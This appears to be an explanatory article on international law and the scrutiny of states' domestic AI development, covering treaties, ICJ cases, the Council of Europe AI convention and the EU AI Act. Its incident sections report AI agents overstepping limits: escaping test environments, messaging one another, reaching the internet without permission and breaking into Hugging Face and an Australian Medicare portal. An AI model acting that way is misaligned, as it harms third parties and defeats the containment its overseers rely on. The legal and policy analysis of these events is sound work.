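# Whether Other States May Scrutinise a State's Domestic AI Development under International Agreements

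## What does it mean for one state to scrutinise another's AI development?

International scrutiny of AI development means that other states, or a body acting for them, examine how a state builds AI or lets companies build it on its territory. Governments already accept this in other fields. Inspectors count nuclear material in foreign reactors, and diplomats in Geneva question one another about prisons and police. The practice barely exists for AI, and as of December 2026 no treaty in force gives one state a general right to inspect another's AI development. Interest in the issue grew that year after AI systems that an American company was running internally broke into outsiders' computers, including some belonging to an Australian government agency.

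### Treaties, parties and consent

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A state becomes a party by formally binding itself to the treaty, usually through ratification, which confirms its government's earlier signature. Signature alone commits a government to much less. For example, the United States signed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions in 1996 but did not ratify it in the next 25 years, so it was not a party during that time.

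Under the principle of state consent, a treaty creates duties only for its parties. Other states, however many, cannot ordinarily impose a treaty on a state that has refused it. The main exception is the United Nations Security Council, which can bind all UN members on matters of international peace and security. This power is of limited use for AI because the United States and China, home to the leading developers, can each veto the Council's decisions.

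A state can also consent to a rule without consenting to checks on its compliance. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but set up no body to find out whether anyone was using it. A state could similarly promise to develop AI safely without giving anyone the right to check that it does.

Without an international obligation, a state can decide for itself which AI laboratories to fund and whether companies need a licence, and it doesn't have to explain its reasons to other governments. The matters that international law leaves to each state are called its domestic jurisdiction, which shrinks as the state takes on obligations. A related rule, non-intervention, forbids states to coerce one another on those matters. Much of what governments do to learn about each other falls well short of coercion. A government needs no treaty to read a rival's published statutes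 or question its ambassador. A treaty adds a duty on the other state to answer questions or allow inspections.

### Five forms of scrutiny

The mildest form of scrutiny is a question from one government to another. The second government may ignore it unless a treaty requires a reply, sometimes by a deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, gives a party ten days to answer another's request for clarification. A poor answer has no direct consequence, because nobody is responsible for judging it, but the government that asked can cite the evasion when it pursues a stronger form of scrutiny.

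Reporting turns occasional questions into a routine. The state under review gathers the facts, sets them out in a common format and sends them by a deadline to a secretariat or a committee of experts. If the committee finds the report incomplete or the state's conduct poor, it publishes its concerns and asks for more in the next report. The weakness is that the state chooses which facts to include and may face little consequence for reporting late beyond being publicly listed as late.

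In a peer review, other governments read the reports, ask questions and make recommendations. The best-known example is the Universal Periodic Review, in which the Human Rights Council reviews every UN member in turn. The state sends a delegation, answers questions in public and responds to each recommendation, which it is free to reject. The consequences of a bad review are embarrassment and the prospect of hearing the same recommendations again a few years later. How much these matter depends partly on which governments made the criticisms, since reviewers have their own alliances and rivalries.

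A formal complaint goes further because one party alleges that another has broken a particular obligation and takes the matter to a court, a committee or a meeting of the parties. The accused state must answer the allegation under whatever procedure it accepted when it joined the agreement. A court's judgment is binding, but a committee's opinion usually is not. In some cases, the injured party may suspend some of its own obligations in response. States use the procedure sparingly because a complaint damages relations and can provoke another in return.

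In an inspection, foreign inspectors enter a state's facilities. They are usually staff of an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though some treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia let each side send its own officials. The host must admit the inspectors, show them records and let them take measurements, but managed-access rules may allow it to conceal secrets unrelated to compliance. Some visits are routine, while others are challenge inspections, which one party requests at short notice because it suspects a breach. The inspectors report to the body's governing organ, which can demand correction and, in the IAEA's case, refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

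This order reflects how far outsiders reach into a state's affairs, and ranking by consequences could give a different order. Losing a court case may hurt a government more than any inspection would. Other states may also learn more from a full and honest report than from a guided tour of a data centre.

### What there is to examine

A reviewer interested in AI could look at six things:

- laws and regulators: which duties a government places on developers, which agency enforces them, and with what staff and budget. Much of this is public already.
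- chips and data centres: how many specialised processors a country has, where they stand and how much electricity they draw. Inspectors can count hardware, but a hall full of chips looks much the same to a visitor whether it is producing a new model or serving customers.
- training runs: the computations that produce AI models. Developers measure their size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that the chips perform. A reviewer could ask for that total, or for the data and methods, which companies guard as trade secrets.
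- model tests: what a developer tried to find out about a model, what the model proved able to do, and how well the test environment contained it.
- deployment: who may use a model, for which purposes and with which safeguards. Military use belongs here, and governments are likely to resist showing it.
- incidents: what went wrong, when the developer noticed and whom it told.

A state can review another state's AI laws more easily than test results or incident records, but the laws reveal far less about any particular model. Companies usually hold those results and records, and their government can obtain them only if the law provides for it.

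When a government runs an AI project itself, the conduct under review is the state's own, because international law treats its agencies' acts as acts of the state. The government also holds the facts, so other parties can ask it directly what it built and how it tested it. If it refuses to answer, it will usually cite military secrecy.

Private companies, however, build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The state's own conduct is then its supervision of those companies, including whether it made rules for developers, whether anyone enforced them, and how officials responded to warnings. A company's failure is not automatically a breach by its government. The government may also have less information to share with other states, because it can pass on only what it has the power to obtain. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge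 Group, told VOA, the US international broadcaster, that before Washington and Beijing could use a planned channel to warn each other of AI incidents, both would need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. Reviewing a private industry under a treaty therefore depends first on national law. The two kinds of review can overlap, as when a private laboratory works under a defence contract.

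### Why development at home can concern others: two incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. Agents built on those models (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and went public the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and stated that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. A test that its operators meant to contain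 can therefore do damage elsewhere, and the victim may be unable to tell where the damage comes from. It is less clear whether any of the damage crossed a border, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States and Hugging Face did not name the countries where the breached servers were located.

The evidence that might have given earlier warning was inside OpenAI. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, in the weeks before the attack, the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, one internal team saw agents in late May leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research,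 later analysed the episode, but at OpenAI's request and only for the days from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore did not cover the May observations. A foreign government could not have learned about those observations by reading American AI statutes in June.

One foreign authority, the European Commission (the European Union's executive), did question the companies. It heard from OpenAI before the company disclosed its own part in the attack, and from Anthropic, a rival American developer, about break-ins at three organisations during its own tests, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October, Euronews was describing the matter as an investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and wanted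 details on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, in which the German site Hardwareluxx relays the Euronews report. *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, from the Greek outlet Newsit, cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, and that formal proceedings might open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

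The Commission can question companies under the EU's AI Act, which applies to those that offer models on the European market. It does so without involving the US government, so this is market regulation that extends abroad and not yet scrutiny of one state by others. The Act's limits are also disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before release, though not testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) found it unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed test. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*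 that the same attack showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

The Australian case clearly crossed a border. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working on a request to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that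 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese also conceded that investigators would have to explain why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

The complaint that Albanese described went to a company. No AI treaty would have obliged the United States to answer if Australia had asked how it supervises such work. Albanese was also one of 22 leaders who called that month for an institution able to "enable verification", in a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is unclear whether the United States owed Australia anything over the breach, because a private company ran the agent and, by OpenAI's account, nobody intended the intrusion.

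It is also unclear whether a case like this would be serious enough for one government to notify another. Triolo expects the planned US–China channel to be used when, among other cases, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover a breach like the Medicare one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, access to some non-public files on a statistics portal would probably go unreported.

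## Does international law leave AI development to each state alone?

International law mostly leaves AI development to each state, but only where no international rule applies. A state can accept such a rule by treaty. Without a treaty, an older duty to prevent serious harm across borders may cover some AI development, though international courts have developed that duty in relation to fumes, mines and greenhouse gases rather than software. Neither kind of obligation automatically lets other governments inspect a laboratory.

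### Article 2(7) of the UN Charter

Governments that reject outside questions about their internal affairs often cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. Under this article, nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state" or requires members to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. The article restrains the UN but does not regulate what one government may ask another, or what a body created by a separate AI treaty may do. The drafters also did not list which matters are domestic or name anyone to settle disputes about them.

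Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in states' domestic matters, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to peace. If the Security Council found that an AI project threatened international peace, it could order the host state to admit inspectors, and the state could not refuse on the ground that the project was a domestic matter. The Council ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors in 1991, but the United States and China could veto any such order against themselves.

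### What makes a matter domestic

The leading account of domestic jurisdiction is older than the Charter. In November 1921, France and the authorities of its protectorates issued decrees that imposed nationality on many people born in Tunis and French Morocco, including some whom Britain regarded as British subjects. When Britain proposed arbitration, France replied that nationality was a matter for the territorial authority alone, and relied on a clause in the Covenant of the League of Nations that resembled Article 2(7) of the Charter. The League's Council then asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, whether the dispute was solely a domestic matter.

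In *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against France in a dispute with Britain over nationality. The Court defined domestic matters as those that international law does not, in principle, regulate, even if they "very closely concern the interests of more than one State". An effect on other countries is therefore not enough to make a matter international. Whether a matter is domestic is "an essentially relative question", because the answer changes as international relations develop. Nationality was still domestic in principle in 1923, but a state's obligations to other states may limit its discretion even on a domestic matter, and a dispute over those obligations is international. Britain had cited its treaties with Morocco (1856) and Tunis (1875), which France said had lapsed. Settling that disagreement required applying international law,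 so the dispute was not solely a domestic matter for France.

The Permanent Court of International Justice also said that a state does not make a dispute international merely by complaining or by mentioning a treaty. The legal grounds it cites must justify a provisional conclusion that they matter to the dispute. A state that meets this test has not yet won its case, and the Court stressed that France might still turn out to have had the right to issue its decrees.

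After the Medicare breach, Australia had an obvious interest in how the United States supervises companies such as OpenAI, but under this reasoning that interest did not by itself remove the subject from American domestic jurisdiction. A summit declaration that creates no legal obligations would not remove it either. If both countries had joined a treaty with a clause on containing AI agents during tests, Australia could have relied on that clause, and the United States could no longer have answered that its supervision was a purely domestic matter.

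### Giving up freedom by treaty

A state that agrees to let others examine its laboratories remains fully sovereign under the reasoning of a Permanent Court judgment from August 1923. In 1921, Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions for Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal because it wanted to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. However, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. The Court rejected the argument that this obligation was incompatible with Germany's sovereignty. It ruled that a treaty does restrict how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that the ability to make such commitments is itself an attribute of sovereignty.

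*Wimbledon* is an awkward case to cite for the value of consent, because the victors of the First World War had dictated the Treaty of Versailles to Germany. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. The Convention does not clearly extend this rule to economic pressure, so a state that joined an AI treaty to keep its supply of advanced chips would probably still be bound.

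A state can bind itself even on subjects closer to the core of government than AI. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found nothing to stop a state from making a binding promise to hold free elections. States can also make political rather than legal commitments. In the 1991 Moscow Document, for example, European and North American governments accepted that their human rights commitments were of legitimate concern to one another.

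### Coercion and armaments in the Nicaragua case

The 1986 ruling came in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, which had armed and financed rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice had confirmed its jurisdiction in November 1984, partly on the basis of a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. The United States called this decision "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and took no further part in the case.

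The International Court of Justice (1986) explained that an intervention is unlawful if it concerns a choice that a state may make freely, such as its political or economic system, and uses coercion to influence that choice. Arming Nicaraguan rebels met both conditions. By twelve votes to three, the Court also found that mining Nicaragua's waters in early 1984 broke the rules against intervention and the use of force.

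The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by about 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. The Court did not regard these economic measures as a breach of the customary rule of non-intervention, although it found that the embargo breached the 1956 treaty. It spent only a sentence on whether they breached the customary rule, and states still disagree about when economic pressure becomes coercion. Refusing to sell chips until the buyer explains its safety rules would probably not amount to coercion, though it might breach a trade agreement. A cyberattack meant to force another government to abandon a training run would be much harder to defend.

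Once a state has accepted a treaty obligation to test its models, it is no longer free to decide whether to test them. Pressure to honour that obligation therefore doesn't meet the first condition for unlawful intervention, and both conditions are required. The ban on the use of force still applies.

In the same judgment, the Court held that no rule limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this principle applies to all states. It therefore declined to examine the United States' argument that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent.

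On its face, a state's freedom to build as many tanks as it likes is a strong precedent for AI laboratories. On that reasoning, other states can hardly claim a general right to limit its chips, data centres or training runs, most of which also serve civilian purposes. The same applies to military AI. A government that wants a binding limit on another's computing power has to negotiate one or obtain it from the Security Council.

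The holding, however, concerns how much a state may possess, not how its activities affect others. An AI agent can cause harm abroad while its developer is still using it only internally, unlike a tank in a depot. A state's freedom to train a large model does not entitle it to let that model damage a neighbour's hospitals. The words "or otherwise" also support this conclusion, because states can accept rules through custom, meaning general practice that they regard as legally binding. The duty to prevent cross-border harm is one such rule.

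### Suing over a breach that injured someone else

Usually the injured state brings the complaint, which would leave little room for scrutiny of AI development before something goes wrong. Some treaties, though, protect an interest that all their parties share, so a party may be able to complain without being injured itself. The Court moved towards this view in *Wimbledon*, when it admitted claims by Italy and Japan even though neither could show a financial loss.

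In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), Belgium complained that Senegal had neither prosecuted nor extradited Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom victims accused of torture. Belgium claimed to be specially affected because some complainants had Belgian nationality. The International Court held that every party to the Convention against Torture shares an interest in compliance and may therefore demand that another party end a breach, so it did not need to rely on Belgium's claim.

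In November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), this was the first time a country with no direct connection to the alleged crimes had used its membership of the convention to bring a case. The Court provisionally accepted in January 2020 that The Gambia could sue, and confirmed this in 2022. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the 2022 ruling held that The Gambia did not have to show that it was directly affected, because every party has an interest in seeing the convention's obligations upheld.

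Judge Xue Hanqin of China dissented on this point in both cases. In her view, a state's interest in seeing others comply does not give it a right to take them to court unless the treaty's text grants one. The majority's position is now settled for torture and genocide, but she identified an uncertainty about new treaties. An AI agreement meant to protect everyone from systems that escape human control would resemble the Genocide Convention, but if two rivals simply agreed to cap each other's computing power, a third state would have a weak claim to enforce the deal. Negotiators can remove the doubt by specifying in the treaty who may complain.

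The International Court of Justice restated in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that a state not injured by a breach may demand that the breach stop, that it not recur and that the victims receive reparation, but may not claim reparation for itself. The Court applied this approach on 19 November 2026, when it found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that the judgment lets an uninjured state seek both restitution and compensation for the targeted group's benefit.

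Even if a state has a right to complain, the Court can hear the complaint only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, making general declarations in advance or joining a treaty that refers disputes to the Court. Belgium relied on such a clause in the Convention against Torture, which requires states to negotiate and attempt arbitration first. The Gambia relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets parties take disputes over the Convention's interpretation or violation to the Court, according to Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths*.

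The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had not opted out of Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which refers disputes to the International Court of Justice. China has opted out, and the United States has reserved the right to refuse its consent in each case, so the same suit against either would have failed at the outset unless the defendant agreed to appear. Neither country currently accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, and the United States withdrew its acceptance during the Nicaragua dispute. An AI treaty would need a clause referring disputes to a court, and a ban on reservations to that clause, before other states could rely on suing the two leading AI powers.

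Litigation is also slow compared with AI development. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. Interim orders come sooner. About ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, according to the dates in Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. In its November judgment, the Court found that Myanmar had not preserved the evidence as ordered. Regan points out in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the Court cannot enforce its own rulings, though the Security Council may act on them. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Council resolution calling for US compliance with the Nicaragua judgment.

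### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Without an AI treaty, a government worried about another state's AI development would have to rely mainly on the duty to prevent cross-border harm. The duty goes back to a dispute over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms and forests in the United States. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state when the injury is serious and established by "clear and convincing evidence". In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court stated the duty more broadly, holding that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

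The 2025 climate opinion gives the most detailed account of the environmental version of the duty. The Court applied the duty to the climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another and not a diffuse global process. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must make a proper effort but is not required to guarantee success. It needs laws, officials who enforce them, and some way of monitoring public and private operators. It must also seek scientific information about the risks, assess those risks, and in some cases notify and consult other states. More capable states must do more, and the standard rises with the probability and severity of the harm. A state must take plausible signs of danger into account even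 when the science is uncertain.

On this account, the fact that a private company ran the agent would not defeat Australia's claim in the Medicare case. Australia would have to show that American supervision was inadequate, but not that American officials directed the agent or intended the intrusion.

It is still unclear whether the duty applies at all. The climate opinion concerns the environment, and a break-in at a statistics portal does not cause environmental harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published draft articles on preventing cross-border harm in 2001, but they cover only activities that may cause harm through their physical consequences. They might cover an AI agent that shut down a foreign power station, but probably not one that copied files. The broader Corfu principle is not limited to physical consequences, but it covers only what a state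 knowingly allows. Nothing on the public record indicates that the US government knew of the Medicare breach while it was happening. Governments also disagree about how the principle applies to computer networks. In national statements that the UN published in 2021, Germany and the Netherlands treated due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation, while the United States and Britain saw too little state practice to support one.

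The Court called the standard for climate change stringent because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, had established the risk beyond dispute. Researchers disagree far more about how likely frontier AI is to cause a catastrophe, which weakens the case for an equally strict standard. But a government that ignored an AI system's documented escape from a test environment could hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

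Other countries currently have a firmer legal basis for asking about a data centre's emissions than about the AI model inside it. The climate opinion covers greenhouse gases from private industry and calls for impact assessments of particularly significant projects. A very large data centre with its own gas turbines might be such a project. The Court also held that the duty to protect the climate is owed to all states, so a country could allege a breach without proving that it had been injured itself.

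### Why a duty of care gives no right of entry

If the duty does apply to AI, it requires the host state to take care but leaves the checking to that state. The climate opinion confirms that each state determines in its own law or licensing process what a particular environmental impact assessment must contain. Where the duty requires consultation, the two governments must discuss the risk in good faith, but foreign officials gain no authority to enter a building or copy its records. The opinion does warn governments against presenting their climate efforts as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". That passage concerns the duty to cooperate, and the scrutiny it mentions can consist of questions, reports or a lawsuit.

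In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's breach of its duty to warn ships of a minefield did not entitle Britain to enter Albanian waters and investigate. Two British destroyers had struck mines there in October 1946, killing more than forty people. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and recovered mines to use as evidence, which Britain argued might otherwise disappear. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths because it must have known of the minefield and had given no warning. But the Court also held, unanimously, that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

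In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain use inference and circumstantial evidence to prove that Albania knew about the minefield, because Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. A state harmed by a foreign AI system could ask for the same treatment. It might use its own server logs and a pattern of similar incidents to argue that the host government must have known. The claim could still fail if the host government kept evidence secret, since the Court drew no conclusion against Britain when it refused to hand over naval orders the Court had requested.

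### One training run in three legal situations

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A begins a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A former employee tells state B that an earlier model escaped its test environment and reached computers abroad. State B asks state A what happened and how the company will contain the new model.

If no treaty applies, state A may decline to answer state B's questions, and B's best argument is the duty to prevent harm. States have never turned the International Law Commission's draft articles on this duty into a treaty, and A can reply that they do not cover software. If A accepted them as a guide, B would send a documented explanation of its fears and the two governments would consult. A could withhold industrial secrets and data vital to national security, but would have to share as much as it could. If they still disagreed after six months, B could ask for an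 impartial fact-finding commission. If A refuses to follow the articles, B may publish its concerns, stop its aid or, if no trade agreement prevents it, restrict sales of chips. It may not send inspectors uninvited or disable the data centre. B may suspend its own obligations towards A in response only if A has broken international law, and if B is wrong about that, B is itself in breach.

Suppose states A and B have agreed by treaty to let no company train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP until it has tested the model's containment, but the treaty has no monitoring clause. A can no longer call the matter domestic, but it can reply that the company ran the tests and that it has kept its promise, and B has no right to see the results. To press a complaint, B must show that the tests did not take place, mostly from evidence that A and the company hold. If the treaty refers disputes to the International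 Court of Justice, the judges can ask A for documents, formally note a refusal and order interim measures. Another party to the treaty could also sue if the promise protects an interest common to all parties. If the treaty has no dispute clause, B can demand compliance, take proportionate countermeasures or, if the breach is serious enough, seek to suspend the treaty. All of these options still require B to establish a breach that it cannot observe directly.

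Suppose the treaty also has a monitoring clause, which requires the parties to report every run above the threshold, answer one another's questions within ten days, and admit inspectors from a joint secretariat to the data centres concerned. If A misses the deadline for answering B's question, it breaks the treaty, whether or not the model is dangerous. B can prove the breach from the date of its letter. If A does answer, the secretariat can check its answers on site.

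B still has only the rights that the treaty's text gives it. If the clause lets inspectors count chips and check the size of the run, they cannot demand the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the log of the earlier escape. If it provides for inspection by the secretariat's staff, B cannot send its own officials. A also needs a domestic law that requires the company to admit inspectors, though under the Vienna Convention the lack of one does not excuse a breach. If the treaty allows withdrawal, A can give notice and leave, and after the notice period B can again only ask questions, which A may ignore.

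## Which agreements on AI already let states review one another?

No agreement in force in December 2026 gives states a general right to review each other's AI development. The European Union comes closest, because its members share an AI law and can take one another to court for failing to apply it. A Council of Europe treaty would require governments to report to one another on AI, but by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The United Nations has two new bodies that study and discuss AI without examining any particular country. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not made the terms public.

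### The Council of Europe convention

On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to all three, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

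The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. In October, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a status page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027, and the first reports might not arrive until 2029.

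The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence provides for scrutiny mainly through reports. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on how it applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with risks from private companies. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, where the parties' representatives can discuss problems and recommend how to interpret and apply the convention.

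The Conference could turn this reporting into a peer review like the one in the Human Rights Council, but the convention does not require a government to answer questions about its report or require the Conference to judge that report. The Conference will decide the format and process for the reports under its own rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. A party that dislikes close questioning can therefore hold out for a mild procedure.

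The convention also requires parties to exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks found in research or in private companies. In principle, this would cover warning signs like those OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack. However, parties need only share information "as appropriate", and the convention sets no deadline for answering another party's question.

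A party that believes another is breaking the convention can negotiate, raise the matter in the Conference or propose another peaceful way to settle it. It cannot take the dispute to a court unless the other side agrees, because the convention has no equivalent of the clauses that Belgium and The Gambia relied on. In 2024, a law firm writing on LexBlog considered enforcement against a party unlikely but expected the Conference to increase public pressure on governments. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) also hoped that year that reporting and peer pressure would bring progress over time. The Conference cannot start work until the convention is in force.

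The convention does not provide for international inspections. Each party must set up or designate its own oversight bodies, which must be independent and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Such a body might well enter a laboratory if national law allows it, but other parties would learn only what the government chose to report. They could at least ask in the Conference how many staff the body has and whether it has ever used its powers.

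### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also doesn't have to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. No outside body checks whether a government has used this exemption honestly. The Conference may make recommendations on what the exemption covers, but they would not be binding. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the convention is not an authoritative interpretation either.

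A further exclusion covers research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. It does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the duty to exchange information still applies to excluded systems. If the United States and Australia had both been parties at the time of the Medicare breach, they could have disagreed about whether this exclusion applied. The United States might have said that OpenAI's agent was an unreleased internal system. Australia could have replied that the company's staff were already using it, and that an agent able to retrieve non-public files from a health insurer threatens privacy. Australia has not signed the convention, so it could not make this argument.

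The convention is less strict about private companies than about public authorities. Each party must address the risks companies create, but may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, which the EU will do through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. PACE's committee regretted the unequal treatment and wanted all member states to apply the convention fully to companies.

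Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* traces this option to the United States and its non-European allies. Javadi writes that the EU gave way because the United States might otherwise have left the negotiations. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The compromise matters for scrutiny because private companies develop most frontier AI. A party that chose other measures might fill its report with the government's own use of AI and write very little about the companies training the largest models.

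Leaving is easy, since a party can withdraw at any time with a little over three months' notice.

### The European Union's AI Act

EU members bound by the convention would still apply EU rules between themselves. The most important of these is the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. It used this power when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins.

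The Commission usually begins by asking a company for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if the Commission suspects a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models, it may evaluate the model. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat. It can then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. After the evaluation, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

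These powers allow much closer scrutiny of AI development than the reports under the Council of Europe convention, but they apply to companies rather than states. When the Commission evaluates a French company's model, it uses authority that France and the other members have transferred to the EU, and the French government cannot block the evaluation. An American company that offers models in the EU must cooperate too, but the US government takes no part. If the company uses a model only internally and never offers it in the EU, the Commission has a much weaker basis for asking about it.

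The EU AI Act also provides for some review of member states. Every two years, each government must report to the Commission on whether its national AI authorities have enough money and staff. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which discusses them and may make recommendations. This is a modest form of peer review, but it covers only regulators' resources and does not directly show what AI laboratories are building.

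If a member state fails to apply the Act, the EU's founding treaties also allow the Commission or another member state to take that state to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court's judgments are binding, and if the government ignores one, the Commission can ask the Court to impose a financial penalty. The Commission brings nearly all such cases, and governments have sued one another only a handful of times since the 1950s.

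The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If a system also has civilian uses, the Act still covers those uses. The founding treaties leave national security to each member, so a defence ministry that builds its own AI system need not show it to the Commission or to other governments.

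Rivals would find this arrangement hard to copy. EU members already had a common legislature and a court with compulsory jurisdiction when they adopted the AI Act, and a member that wanted to escape the Act would have to leave the single market or accept its rules from outside. The United States and China share no such institutions.

### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish an annual summary report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States and one other country voted against.

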